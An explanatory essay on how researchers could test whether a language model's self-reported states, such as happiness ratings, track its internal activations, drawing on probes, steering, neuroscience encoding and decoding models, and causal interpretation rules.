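# Testing whether a language model's self-reports track its internal states, using encoding and decoding models

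## What is being tested, and what do encoding and decoding models do?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, can make self-reports, which are statements, in words or as numbers, about their own current state. For example, a user partway through a conversation might ask a model to "rate how happy you are right now, from 0 to 9", and the model might answer 7. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026), a study of what such numbers measure, used that wording. Developers already collect these ratings. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has models rate their own sentiment on a numeric scale in its welfare assessments, which consider whether the way people treat a model could matter morally.

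There is no agreed measure of happiness against which to check a language model's answer of 7. But before the model produces that digit, it computes many intermediate numbers, which researchers with access to the model can record. If some of these numbers differ in a regular way between conversations that go well and conversations that go badly, researchers can check whether the model's ratings agree with them. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) found possible candidates in Claude Sonnet 4.5, in the form of internal representations of emotion concepts. Researchers can compare reports with internal states without knowing whether the model feels anything, and the comparison would not settle that question.

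Neuroscientists have long faced a similar problem with people's reports and recordings of their brain activity, and they relate the two using statistical models. Encoding models predict brain activity from what the person reported, saw or did, and decoding models make the reverse prediction. Applying these methods to a language model requires defining a few terms first.

### Tokens, layers and activations

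A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program draws one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. So a rating of 7 is a token that had a high probability at that point. Martorell and Bianchi average the ten digits instead of drawing one, weighting each digit by the model's probability for it. A model that puts 0.5 on 7, 0.3 on 8 and 0.2 on 6 gets a rating of 7.1. This average changes even when the probabilities shift too little to change the printed answer.

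Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design built around a stack of layers (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96). The model first turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. Each layer then reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) gave the standard description of this in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, where they call the running list the residual stream. After layer ℓ, the residual stream at one token is just a sum:

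h(ℓ) = embedding + output of layer 1 + … + output of layer ℓ

An activation is this list of numbers at one layer for one token. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Inside each layer, a component called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and another, called the multilayer perceptron, processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into probabilities for the next token. When the model is about to produce a digit, the activation at that position can therefore carry information from the whole conversation and the rating question.

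Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares activations to neural activity, partly because both are hard to read directly. To read a single property, researchers usually use a probe, a simple decoding model trained for that property alone. Martorell and Bianchi built their happiness probe by having a model answer 20 to 24 neutral questions twice, once when instructed to be happy and once when instructed to be sad. They averaged the activations over each response and subtracted the sad mean from the happy one. After some rescaling, the difference becomes a direction v, a vector of length one with as many entries as the activation. The probe score for an activation h is h · v, the sum of the products of matching entries. For a toy activation h = (1, 2, 5) and v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the score is 0.6 + 1.6 + 0 = 2.2.

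The same direction can also be used to steer the model, which means adding a chosen vector to its activations while it runs. In the additive form described in *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026), the vector is a scaled concept direction, so h becomes h + αv. In the toy case, α = 3 changes (1, 2, 5) to (2.8, 4.4, 5) and raises the probe score by exactly 3, to 5.2, without any change to the text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) uses steering to test self-reports and calls the method concept injection. He adds the vector for a known concept and checks whether the model reports it. To get a vector for "all caps", for example, he subtracts the activations on a control prompt from those on a prompt in capital letters.

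### Predicting in two directions

*Encoding and decoding in fMRI* (2011), a review of brain-imaging methods, defines encoding as using stimuli to predict activity, and decoding as using activity to predict information about the stimuli. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) expresses both as conditional probabilities. Let X be the measured activity and C the experimental condition. An encoding model is P(X | C), the probability of each pattern of activity given the condition. A decoding model is P(C | X), the probability of each condition given the activity. C can be a stimulus or the subject's response to it, so C can also be a self-report.

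A small invented example shows both. Take activations with only two entries, x₁ and x₂, and two kinds of conversation, gloomy (C = 0) and cheerful (C = 1). A linear encoding model might come out as

x₁ = 0.5 + 2C + noise
x₂ = 1 + noise

It predicts that the activation will be around (0.5, 1) in gloomy conversations and around (2.5, 1) in cheerful ones. Only the first entry changes with the mood.

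The decoding model starts from the activation. A textbook case from Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, is a classifier that takes a pattern of brain responses and returns "cat" or "dog", by computing a weighted sum of the responses and comparing it with a threshold. For the two moods, the weights follow from the encoding model by Bayes' rule. If the noise in each entry is independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, and both kinds of conversation are equally common, the logarithm of the odds that a conversation is cheerful works out as

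log odds = 2x₁ − 3

The decoder gives even odds that the conversation was cheerful when x₁ = 1.5, and a probability of about 0.88 when x₁ = 2.5. It doesn't use x₂, which carries no information about mood, so the two models are not interchangeable. We can derive the decoder from the encoding model in a few lines, but we can't learn from the decoder alone that x₂ stays close to 1, or even that it exists. *Encoding and decoding in fMRI* makes the general point that an encoding model can in principle describe a region's responses completely, while a decoding model can describe them only in part.

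Researchers estimate the weights from one set of data and check the predictions on another, because a model with thousands of weights can fit its training data by chance. Kriegeskorte and Douglas write that when a decoder passes this check, the activity contains the information in a form the decoder can use. Passing the check doesn't show whether the rest of the system uses that information.

A decoder applied to the model's last activation can predict a self-rating, such as the 7, almost perfectly, because the model computes the digit from that activation. This holds whatever the rating reflects, and even if it reflects no internal state. Testing whether the rating tracks a state therefore requires a measure of the state that does not come from the answer, such as a probe score over the conversation before anyone asks for the rating. A decoding model can then show whether that earlier activity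 predicts the rating, and an encoding model can show how, and how much, the earlier activity differs between conversations that end in a 3 and those that end in a 7.

### Why a fluent answer is weak evidence

We can't simply take the model's word for it, because language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, in which people constantly describe what they feel and how they think. A model can therefore produce a convincing description of an inner state without the description depending on any state of its own. Lindsey calls this training data a "playbook" for acting like an introspective agent. Later training adds to the problem. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a short companion to the paper by Sofroniew and colleagues, notes that it pushes models to act like a character with human-like characteristics, and a contented, slightly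 modest character would answer about 7.

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The description had six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and the last contained the claim that Gemini had "read the poem aloud several times", which it had no means of doing. The description also included choosing a simple rhyme scheme, and the rhyme in the first two lines presumably did influence the lines after them. So a report that is mostly imitation can still contain roughly true statements, and finding one proves little about introspection. The imitation doesn't prove that introspection is absent either, as both Lindsey and Comșa and Shanahan point out. A model could have some access to its states and also make things up.

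### What "tracks" could mean

Comșa and Shanahan propose a deliberately light standard. A self-report counts as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model and if a causal process links the two. They think the report about the elephant poem fails because imitation explains it better than any such link does. A model's report of its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the program draws the next token, can pass. In their example, the model writes a sentence about elephants, then infers that its temperature is low if the sentence is plain or high if it is wild. This meets the causal condition because the temperature affects the sentence, which in turn affects the report.

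It also runs through text that anyone could read. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object to this in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. In their example, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can now report correctly whether they have a fever, and their temperature caused the report, but nobody would call it introspection. The person lacks privileged access, which *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains with the example of hunger. You have your own access to your hunger, while others must infer it from your face, your words or a measurement. Song and colleagues therefore require a process more reliable than any that a third party could run with the same amount of computation or less. Without this limit on computation, no model would have privileged access to anything, because the text and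 the model's fixed weights together determine every activation in an ordinary run, and an outsider with a copy of the model and enough computing power could recompute them all.

Lindsey's definition has four criteria, which *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also adopts. A report can meet some and fail others, so the later questions test each one separately.

The first criterion is accuracy, which means that the description must be correct. Models sometimes fail to meet it, for instance when they claim knowledge they lack. A single rating of 7 on a happiness scale from 0 to 9 cannot be checked for accuracy, because the scale has no unit. Researchers can instead check whether ratings rise and fall with a measured state over many conversations. A model that always answers 7 is not tracking its state, even if 7 suits some of the conversations.

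The second criterion, grounding, requires the description to depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. Lindsey's example of a failure is a model that correctly calls itself a transformer-based language model because training taught it the phrase. Ratings can fail less obviously. A cheerful conversation may separately raise both the probe score and the rating, so that they rise together although neither affects the other. Passive recording cannot rule this out with certainty, which is why researchers change the state directly by steering.

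The third requirement, internality, is that the state influences the report inside the model and not through text the model has already written. Lindsey describes a model that fails this requirement because researchers have steered it to obsess over a concept, and it recognises the obsession after a few sentences of its own output. The temperature report fails for the same reason. As worded, the requirement rules out only the model's own output as a source, but a rating could equally come from the user's messages. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) rules out both by requiring that the report depend on internal states beyond what the input alone provides.

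The last criterion, metacognitive representation, is the hardest to pin down. It requires a metarepresentation, which is an internal state that represents something about another internal state. Suppose researchers ask a model what it is thinking about while stimulating it to say "love". It begins "I am thinking about", and the stimulation supplies the next word. The report is accurate and depends causally on the state through an internal route, but the model did not register anything about its own state before the word appeared. Lindsey therefore requires the model to represent "a thought about love", not just have the impulse to say the word. His experiments test for this indirectly by asking the model whether it notices an unexpected thought. The impulse to say "love" does not by itself produce a "yes", so some further step has to turn that impulse into the answer. He acknowledges that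 the experiments do not demonstrate metarepresentations directly.

Singh and colleagues doubt that correct answers could ever be enough to meet this criterion. They note that sentiment analysis also reads a model's hidden states, yet no one treats it as introspection about sentiment. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an activation passes a threshold. Such a rule could detect interventions reliably and through a direct causal path without monitoring anything. To distinguish it from real self-monitoring, researchers would need experiments in which the two predict different answers and, ultimately, evidence about the model's internal organisation.

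## How does neuroscience link reports of experience to brain activity?

Neuroscientists usually have to ask people what they are thinking at a given moment, but asking can disturb the thought. This is one reason they try to estimate thoughts from brain activity instead. Most use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of tissue called voxels. The signal is noisy and lags behind nerve activity by several seconds, but it gives researchers a list of numbers for each moment, one per voxel, much like a language model's activations.

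### Decoding the tone of a thought

Kim, Lux and colleagues (2024), in *Brain decoding of spontaneous thought*, tried to estimate two properties of free-ranging thoughts: valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a thought is) and self-relevance (how much it concerns the thinker). They trained their decoding models on stories, because stories can resemble thoughts and are much easier to rate moment by moment. They interviewed each of 49 participants and turned the interview into four stories about that person's life. About a week later, participants read their own four stories in the scanner, along with six that everyone read. Afterwards, participants reread all the stories and rated both properties continuously with a tablet pen. These ratings agreed closely with the few valence ratings they had given in the scanner (a correlation of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement).

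From each person's scans the team made 25 average images, one for every combination of five levels of self-relevance and five of valence, to keep the two properties from being correlated. They trained a linear model on 48 participants, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this until each participant had been left out once. The predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.32 for self-relevance and 0.21 for valence.

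The same participants also let their minds wander for about 50 seconds at a time and then briefly described their thoughts, which they rated after the scan. The correlations fell to about 0.05 for both properties, which corresponds to a quarter of one per cent of the variation in the ratings. Two further groups, of 90 and 60 people, rested in the scanner and rated their thoughts at the end. In these groups, the researchers tested whether people whose scans yielded more positive predictions also reported more pleasant thoughts. The valence model's predictions correlated with the reports at 0.30 in the larger group and 0.32 in the smaller one. The self-relevance model's predictions correlated at 0.19 in the larger group. In the smaller group, that model failed at first and succeeded only after the researchers tried a shorter stretch of the scan.

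Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the results for free thinking and rest are no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. The valence result at rest is the most convincing, because the team chose which stretch of the scan to analyse before turning to the second group. The self-relevance model may also partly detect attention, because participants concentrated more on the stories about themselves.

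A 2026 preprint, *Decoding the phenomenology of spontaneous thought using large language-model ratings*, takes its labels from language models instead. Twenty-two participants let their minds wander with their eyes closed during electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp, and later described their thoughts in their own words. Four language models and a panel of human raters scored the descriptions on ten dimensions. The researchers then trained decoders to predict the language models' scores from the EEG. The abstract reports above-chance decoding only for valence. The language models agreed with one another more than the human raters did, but models trained on similar text could make the same mistakes. The decoders' target is also two steps removed from the thought, because it is a model's rating of a person's description. The method is spreading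 anyway because it costs little. *An fMRI dataset of verbalized spontaneous thought with annotated transcripts* (2026) includes language-model ratings for 118 people who thought aloud in a scanner for ten minutes.

### Interviewing one person about 36 moments

The psychologist Russell Hurlburt holds that people often misdescribe their own experience unless they have had careful training. In his method, descriptive experience sampling, a beeper goes off at random, the person notes what they were experiencing just before the beep, and an interviewer questions them about it within a day. Kühn, Fernyhough and colleagues invited him to combine the method with fMRI in *Inner experience in the scanner* (2014). Their participant, an 18-year-old they call Lara, practised on four days of ordinary life and then had nine 25-minute scans with four beeps in each. Hurlburt interviewed her after every scan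 and sorted the 36 moments into categories before anyone analysed the brain data. Lara had been speaking silently to herself in eight of them.

Like an encoding model, the analysis predicted each voxel's activity from Hurlburt's categories. Activity in the left inferior frontal gyrus, a region involved in producing speech, was higher during inner speaking than during Lara's other kinds of experience. It was also higher when she spoke words inwardly than when she seemed to hear her own voice, a distinction that had come up in the interviews.

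The researchers had reasons independent of Lara's reports for looking at this region. Earlier brain-imaging studies had linked it to inner speech, and people with damage there do worse on inner-speech tasks. Lara had also shown activity there in an opening session, when she followed on-screen prompts to imagine saying words such as "pencil". The scans could therefore have failed to match her reports. The test was lenient, though, because the team would have accepted activity in any of several language areas as support. It also relied on only eight moments of inner speaking. The team had recruited five people and describes Lara's case as a proof of principle.

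### Searching for words that fit a recording

Kim's team worked mainly with decoding models and Kühn's with an encoding model. In *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (2023), Tang, LeBel and colleagues combined the two kinds of model to produce running text. Three people listened to 16 hours of spoken stories in a scanner, and the team built a separate decoder for each of them, according to *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023), a summary by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

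Sato and Kobayashi (2025), in *Decoding Semantic Representations in the Brain Under Language Stimuli*, reran the method on open data from three people and explained its steps. A language model first turns each word, together with the five before it, into a list of numbers. An encoding model learns to predict every voxel's response from these numbers, allowing for a delay of two to eight seconds. There are far too many possible sentences to predict the response to each and pick the best match, so the decoder builds the text word by word, using a beam search. A small extra model estimates from activity in the auditory cortex when a new word has arrived. The language model then generates likely continuations, the encoding model predicts the brain response to each, and the decoder keeps the few sequences whose predicted responses are closest to the recording (five, in Sato and Kobayashi's version).

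Suppose the recording from two voxels is (2.0, 1.0), and the encoding model predicts (1.8, 0.9) for "car" and (0.5, 1.5) for "soup". If the noise in each voxel is independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, the recording is about 3.4 times as probable if the word was "car". Bayes' rule shows what else matters:

P(text | activity) ∝ P(activity | text) × P(text)

The encoding model supplies the first factor on the right. The second factor is the probability of the text before considering the brain data. The decoder uses the language model for this factor, but only to choose which words are candidates.

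On new stories, the decoder usually got the gist but not the exact words. When a participant heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", it produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". NIH reports that, by several measures, the output was much closer to the real story than expected by chance.

Some of that closeness comes from the language model. Tang's team had fine-tuned their model on stories from the same radio programme as the test story. When Sato and Kobayashi replaced it with the larger models Llama 3 and OPT, the encoding models predicted brain activity better, but the decoded text scored lower on a standard measure of similarity in meaning. The fine-tuned model scored higher than the larger ones even when it wrote without any brain data. Fluent, plausible output can therefore be mistaken for successful decoding, so the fair comparison is with what the same language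 model writes without a recording. Over the whole story, every model they tested scored above that baseline for all three participants.

*Mind captioning* (Horikawa, 2025) also searches for text that matches brain activity. Six people watched 2,180 short silent videos, and online workers wrote 20 captions for each video. A language model turned the captions into semantic features, lists of numbers that capture their meaning, and linear decoders learned to predict these features from brain activity. A second language model then builds a sentence by starting from a meaningless placeholder and repeatedly replacing and inserting words. Over 100 rounds, the program keeps the versions whose features best match the decoded ones. Tang's team instead predicts brain activity from each candidate text and compares the prediction with the scan. Horikawa also used encoding models to choose the first language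 model, picking from 42 the one whose features best predicted the participants' brain activity.

One could use the resulting descriptions to pick the right video out of 100 about half the time, compared with 1% by guessing. Shuffling the words of a description lowered the accuracy, so the descriptions carried some information about who was doing what to whom. When the participants closed their eyes and recalled the videos, accuracy for the best of them was still nearly 40%. The decoder could have picked up the written cue that told them which video to recall, rather than the memory, but this is less likely because accuracy was lower while they were reading the cue than while they were imagining the video.

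### New data and new tasks

Kim, Tang and Horikawa all tested their decoders on data kept out of training: another person's scans, new stories, and 72 videos, respectively. A decoder can pass such a test and still depend on something specific to the task. In Kim's study, activity in visual areas alone was enough to predict self-relevance while people read. In the resting group of 90, only the default mode network, a set of regions associated with thinking about oneself and with thoughts unrelated to any task, could predict it. A decoder that relied on visual areas would therefore have passed tests on new stories but failed to predict the self-relevance of daydreams.

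Researchers can detect this kind of dependence by changing the task. Tang's decoders, trained on heard stories, could identify which of five short stories a participant was imagining telling, and they produced rough descriptions of silent films. Decoders usually lose accuracy on a new task, however. *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI* (2026) notes that decoders trained on pictures or on language always do worse when tested on the other. Transfer between people is harder still. Tang's team found that a decoder trained on one person failed on another. According to *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models* (2026), researchers have since transferred decoders by first aligning two people's responses to the same silent films. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) recommends using limited scanner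 time to collect many hours from each person rather than to add more people.

A loss of accuracy can be hard to interpret. In Horikawa's recall task, the experimenter knew which video each person was supposed to be imagining, but in Kim's free-thinking task, only the participants knew what they had been thinking. The drop from 0.32 to 0.05 in Kim's task could therefore mean that the decoder failed, that the participants' ratings were poor, or both. Kim's study has no third measurement that could distinguish these possibilities.

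### What counts as the right answer

Researchers judge a decoder by comparing its output with something they already trust. Kim's team used participants' ratings, the EEG preprint used language models' scores of participants' reports, Tang's team used the words of the story, and Horikawa used captions written by people who were not scanned. Horikawa suggests that participants' own reports might make better training data, and would be needed for daydreams and dreams, where there is no video to caption. A 2019 article, *Semantics for Subjective Measures of Perceptual Experience*, argues more generally that brain measures of experience get their validity from introspective reports and from information about the stimulus.

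Doctors usually establish pain by asking the patient, and *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain* (2018) notes that asking is nearly always simpler than scanning. But insurers and courts have reasons to want evidence beyond the patient's word, and Davis (2016), in *Legal and ethical issues of using brain imaging to diagnose pain*, reviews the prospects for a "painometer" based on brain imaging. A test calibrated on patients' reports inherits any error those reports share. It could still flag a claimant whose scan differs from those of other people who report pain. That requires most of the others to have told the truth, and researchers have no such group of trusted reporters for language models.

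Scientists disagree about how far to trust even people's reports of their experience. Fahrenfort and colleagues (2025) had participants rate how clearly they had seen something, and punished certain answers with sounds or lost money. This shifted both the ratings and the brain activity associated with "no experience". They concluded that such scales do not reliably measure what they are meant to. Sandberg and Overgaard (2025), in *Comment on ‘Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures’*, reply that punishment would distort almost any psychological test, and that researchers already treat reports as useful but imperfect. *Putting the “mental” back in “mental disorders”* (2022) argues that the well-known failures of self-report mostly concern the causes of people's behaviour or their long-standing beliefs, rather than what they are feeling at the moment.

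These defences are weaker for language models. Developers train them by rewarding some answers over others, so their situation is more like Fahrenfort's experiment than ordinary use of a rating scale. Researchers therefore can't train a decoder on a model's own happiness ratings, as Kim's team did with people's ratings of stories, and then use it to check those ratings. The labels have to come from somewhere else, such as the events of the conversation, an instruction, or steering. Labels from the conversation can mislead, because the input is not always a good guide to what a listener or a model is doing with it. When Tang's participants silently told themselves a different story while listening, the decoder could not recover the one they were hearing.

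Most of the other methods used with people also work with language models. Researchers can hold out conversations for testing, test a probe on a task it was not trained on, fix their categories before looking at the activations, and use an encoding model to score competing descriptions of a state. Some of this is easier than with people, because activations have no scanner noise or blood-flow delay and researchers can run thousands of conversations with a model. They can also record the model's state before asking about it, so the question cannot change what they measure.

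Of the five studies, Kühn's is the closest to a test of the report itself. Kühn and colleagues note that the agreement could support either the interviews or the scans. It can support the interviews because the evidence about the brain region came from elsewhere. Martorell and Bianchi's happiness probe has a similar origin, since they built it from answers a model gave when instructed to be happy or sad. Lara's scans suggest some caution, because her brain activity was more widespread when she followed a prompt to imagine speaking than when she spoke to herself unprompted. Differences in how the team measured the two may explain this, but prompted inner speech may also differ from the natural kind, and a probe for instructed happiness could misread a state that arises without instructions. The left inferior frontal gyrus was also supported by evidence from brain damage, and a newly built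 probe lacks comparable evidence until researchers change the activations and observe the effects.

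## What can encoding and decoding models show about causes?

Suppose a happiness probe's scores and a model's happiness ratings rise and fall together over a thousand conversations. The ratings meet the grounding criterion only if the state behind the probe's scores also helps cause them. Researchers can sometimes answer causal questions from recordings alone, but most of the answers are negative, such as "this feature does not cause that report". Weichwald and colleagues worked out which causal conclusions require an encoding model, a decoding model, or both. They developed their rules for brain recordings, but note that the rules hold for encoding and decoding models of any experimental data.

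### From stimulus to response

Neuroimaging studies generally assume one causal chain, which Weichwald, Schölkopf and colleagues (2014), in *Causal and anti-causal learning in pattern recognition for neuroimaging*, write as

stimulus → brain activity → response

A sound causes brain activity, and brain activity causes the press of a button. The order in time rules out the reverse, because the activity cannot cause a sound that came before it. For a language model the chain becomes

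prompt → activations → report

where the prompt includes both the conversation and the rating question. One complication is that the first words of a long report are also a stimulus for the rest. Weichwald and colleagues handle such cases by treating each moment as a separate variable. For a self-report, this means looking for possible causes in activations from before its first token.

The experimental condition C can be either the stimulus or the response. If C is the stimulus, an encoding model predicts an effect from its cause, so Weichwald and colleagues call it causal. A decoding model then predicts the cause from the effect, and they call it anti-causal. If C is the response, the decoding model is causal and the encoding model is anti-causal. So a probe trained to tell cheerful prompts from gloomy ones is an anti-causal decoding model, while a regression that predicts ratings from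 activations is a causal one. Researchers can't tell from the fitted weights whether a model is causal or anti-causal.

Researchers can randomly assign the prompts at the start of the chain, but they can't assign the model's answers at the end.

### Two meanings of "relevant"

A feature is one measured number, such as the activity of one voxel, one entry of an activation, or a probe score. Researchers often say that a feature is relevant to a condition, but this means different things in the two models:

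- In encoding, feature Xᵢ is relevant if Xᵢ and C are dependent.
- In decoding, feature Xᵢ is relevant if Xᵢ and C are dependent given all the other features.

The encoding test checks whether each feature, taken alone, varies with the condition C. The decoding test checks whether the best possible decoder would do worse without the feature. Researchers often approximate the decoding test by shuffling one feature's values across trials and checking whether accuracy falls. A feature can carry a lot of information about C but be irrelevant in decoding because other features supply the same information. Decoding can also depend on a feature that carries no information about C by itself, if that feature makes another one more informative.

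Inferring causes from dependence requires some assumptions. One is a principle due to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, that if two variables are dependent, one causes the other or something else causes both. The causal Markov condition is the assumption that once we know a variable's direct causes, only its effects can give us more information about it. Faithfulness is the assumption that every independence in the data results from the causal structure, and not from a coincidence such as two effects canceling exactly.

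Whether an effect counts as direct depends on which features researchers measured. In the chain S → X₁ → X₂, the stimulus S affects X₂ only through X₁. If researchers hadn't measured X₁, X₂ would count as a direct effect of S.

### The rules

Weichwald and colleagues derive eight rules for stimuli and eight for responses. A dash in the table means researchers have not fitted that model.

| Relevant in encoding | Relevant in decoding | If C is a stimulus (prompt) | If C is a response (self-report) |
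|---|---|---|---|
| yes | – | effect of the stimulus (S1) | inconclusive (R1) |
| no | – | not an effect (S2) | not a cause of the response (R2) |
| – | yes | inconclusive (S3) | inconclusive (R3) |
| – | no | inconclusive (S4) | inconclusive (R4) |
| yes | yes | effect of the stimulus (S5) | inconclusive (R5) |
| yes | no | indirect effect only (S6) | not a direct cause (R6) |
| no | yes | provides context (S7) | provides context (R7) |
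| no | no | neither effect nor context (S8) | neither cause nor context (R8) |

Encoding models for stimuli give the clearest evidence about causes because researchers can randomise the stimuli. If they assign cheerful and gloomy prompts at random, nothing else can cause both the prompt and the activations, so any feature that differs between the two groups is an effect of the prompt. When researchers instead relate activations to a response, such as a self-report, a feature may vary with the report because it causes the report or because something else causes both.

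A decoding model alone is inconclusive in either setting. In the chain S → X₁ → X₂, X₂ adds no information about the stimulus once the decoder includes X₁, although X₂ is an effect of the stimulus. In S → X₁ ← X₂, the stimulus has no effect on X₂, but X₂ improves decoding by helping to separate out the part of X₁ that comes from the stimulus. The table calls this second role "context". For responses, X₂ is a cause of R in the chain X₂ → X₁ → R, but it similarly adds nothing to a decoder that includes X₁.

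Encoding and decoding models can show more about causes when used together. Weichwald and colleagues used both to analyze EEG recordings from 17 men given on-screen instructions either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. They separated the recordings into six sources and measured the strength of the 8–14 Hz rhythms in each. All six varied with the instruction, so they were all effects of it. Only two were relevant for decoding the instruction, one in a sensory and motor region and one in a visual region. The other four were therefore indirect effects, and at least one of the two had to be a direct effect, because the instruction must act on some measured source first. This result fits the usual view that the instruction reaches higher-level areas through other areas. The team chose an experiment with a stimulus because one with a response would have left more ambiguity.

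### A self-report is a response

Tests of self-reports belong in the last column of the table, which has four inconclusive entries. Consider an invented model with two probe scores, X₁ for mood and X₂ for friendliness of tone, and a rating R. Let X₁ have a variance of 1, and let the other two follow from it, each with its own independent noise, also of variance 1:

X₂ = X₁ + noise
R = X₁ + noise

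Mood affects both tone and rating, but tone has no effect on the rating. Both scores are relevant in encoding, since their correlations with R are 0.71 for mood (1 / √2) and 0.50 for tone (1 / 2). These correlations alone could mislead a researcher into thinking that both states affect the rating. A regression that predicts R from both scores gives mood a weight of 1 and tone a weight of 0, because tone adds no information about R once we know the mood. Tone is therefore relevant in encoding only, and we can correctly conclude from R6 that it is not a direct cause of the rating.

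It could still be an indirect cause. Suppose that tone comes first, with a variance of 2, and the rest of the model works like this:

X₁ = 0.5 X₂ + noise (variance 0.5)
R = X₁ + noise (variance 1)

Now tone affects mood, and mood affects the rating. Every variance and covariance is the same as before. If the noise is normally distributed, the two versions produce the same distribution of data, so we couldn't tell them apart however many conversations we recorded.

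Mood is relevant in both models, and in both versions it does cause the rating. But R5 doesn't allow that conclusion, because an unmeasured feature might affect the mood score and the rating separately, and the prompt is an obvious candidate. Researchers would most often be in this situation if they got the result they hoped for, that a probe score predicts a model's ratings.

Results that count against a report are more informative. If a happiness score does not vary with the ratings, then by R2 the state it measures doesn't cause them, and the ratings fail the grounding criterion for that state. If the score varies with the ratings but adds nothing to a decoder that also has other features, such as a politeness score, then by R6 any influence it has on the ratings must pass through those features. Researchers could use the two models to shorten a long list of candidate states before testing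 the rest in another way.

### Weights that cancel noise

Decoding weights invite another mistake. Let s be the state that the rating reports and n the informality of the conversation, with s and n independent and each of variance 1. One entry of the activation responds to both, and another responds only to informality:

X₁ = s + n
X₂ = n
R = s

The best decoder is X₁ − X₂, which recovers s exactly. Its weights, 1 and −1, are equally large, although X₂ is uncorrelated with the rating. The decoder uses X₂ only to remove the informality from X₁. By R7, X₂ provides context and does not cause the rating. The relevance of X₂ also depends on what else the researchers measure. If they replaced X₁ with X₁ − X₂, the decoder would need nothing else, and X₂ would be irrelevant in both the encoding and decoding models.

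*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) uses the same arithmetic, with a heartbeat as the nuisance signal. Neuroscientists had often treated large decoder weights as a sign that a brain region carried the signal of interest. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on a map of these weights could remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue. The misleading weight can be the larger one. In another example, one channel separates two conditions fairly well by itself (a correlation of 0.83) and a second channel hardly at all (0.04), but the best decoder reaches 0.92 by giving the second channel twice the weight of the first.

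Their remedy is to convert the weights into what they call an activation pattern, which describes how strongly the decoded signal appears in each feature. For a decoder with a single output ŝ = w · x, the pattern is

a = Σw / Var(ŝ)

where w is the list of weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. In the informality example, X₁ has a variance of 2, X₂ has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. The output is s, with a variance of 1, so

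a₁ = 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1
a₂ = 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0

The weights (1, −1) become the pattern (1, 0), which correctly places the signal in X₁ only. Each entry of the pattern is the covariance between one feature and the decoder's output, divided by the variance of that output. For a decoder fitted by ordinary least squares, the pattern is proportional to the covariances between each feature and the rating, so researchers could get the same information by computing those covariances one feature at a time, without training a decoder.

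Pushing most of the weights to zero doesn't ensure that the important ones remain. Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 data sets with 64 channels and compared the results with the true pattern. The raw weights correlated with it at 0.44, and two common penalties on large weights raised this only to 0.65 and 0.76. The converted patterns correlated with it at between 0.96 and 0.99.

The gap between weights and patterns also appears in language models. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) trained 150 probes on activations from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict which activations would help the model answer a question correctly. The typical cosine between a probe's weights and its pattern (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was only 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen. The pattern was almost identical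 to the difference between the average activations of the two classes, with a cosine of 0.99 for both models. It also changed less than the weights when the researchers trained the same probe on different questions.

Martorell and Bianchi's happiness probe is computed from a difference between averages, so it is closer to a pattern than to a set of decoder weights. It is therefore a better guide to where the difference between instructed happiness and sadness lies, but not necessarily the best way to measure that difference. In the informality example, using the pattern (1, 0) as a probe would return X₁, which still contains the informality and correlates with s at 0.71. Using the weights (1, −1) would return s itself.

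For causal interpretation, the conversion supplies the encoding model that complements the decoder. Weichwald and colleagues point out that it lets researchers apply R2 to a linear decoder, and then R5 to R8, provided all the variables are jointly normal. Without joint normality, zero covariance doesn't guarantee independence. The resulting pattern doesn't establish that a possible cause of the report is an actual cause.

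### When independence misleads

The rules also require faithfulness, and the informality example shows how a language model might violate it. The example doesn't specify how the model produces its rating. If another part of the model holds s and passes it to both X₁ and the rating, R7's conclusion that X₂ is not a cause is correct. But if the model computes the rating as X₁ − X₂, then X₂ is a cause of the rating, even though the data are exactly the same. Its correlation with the rating is still zero because its direct effect cancels the informality that reaches the rating through X₁. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* gives the textbook version, where one variable affects another both directly and through a third, and the two effects sum to zero.

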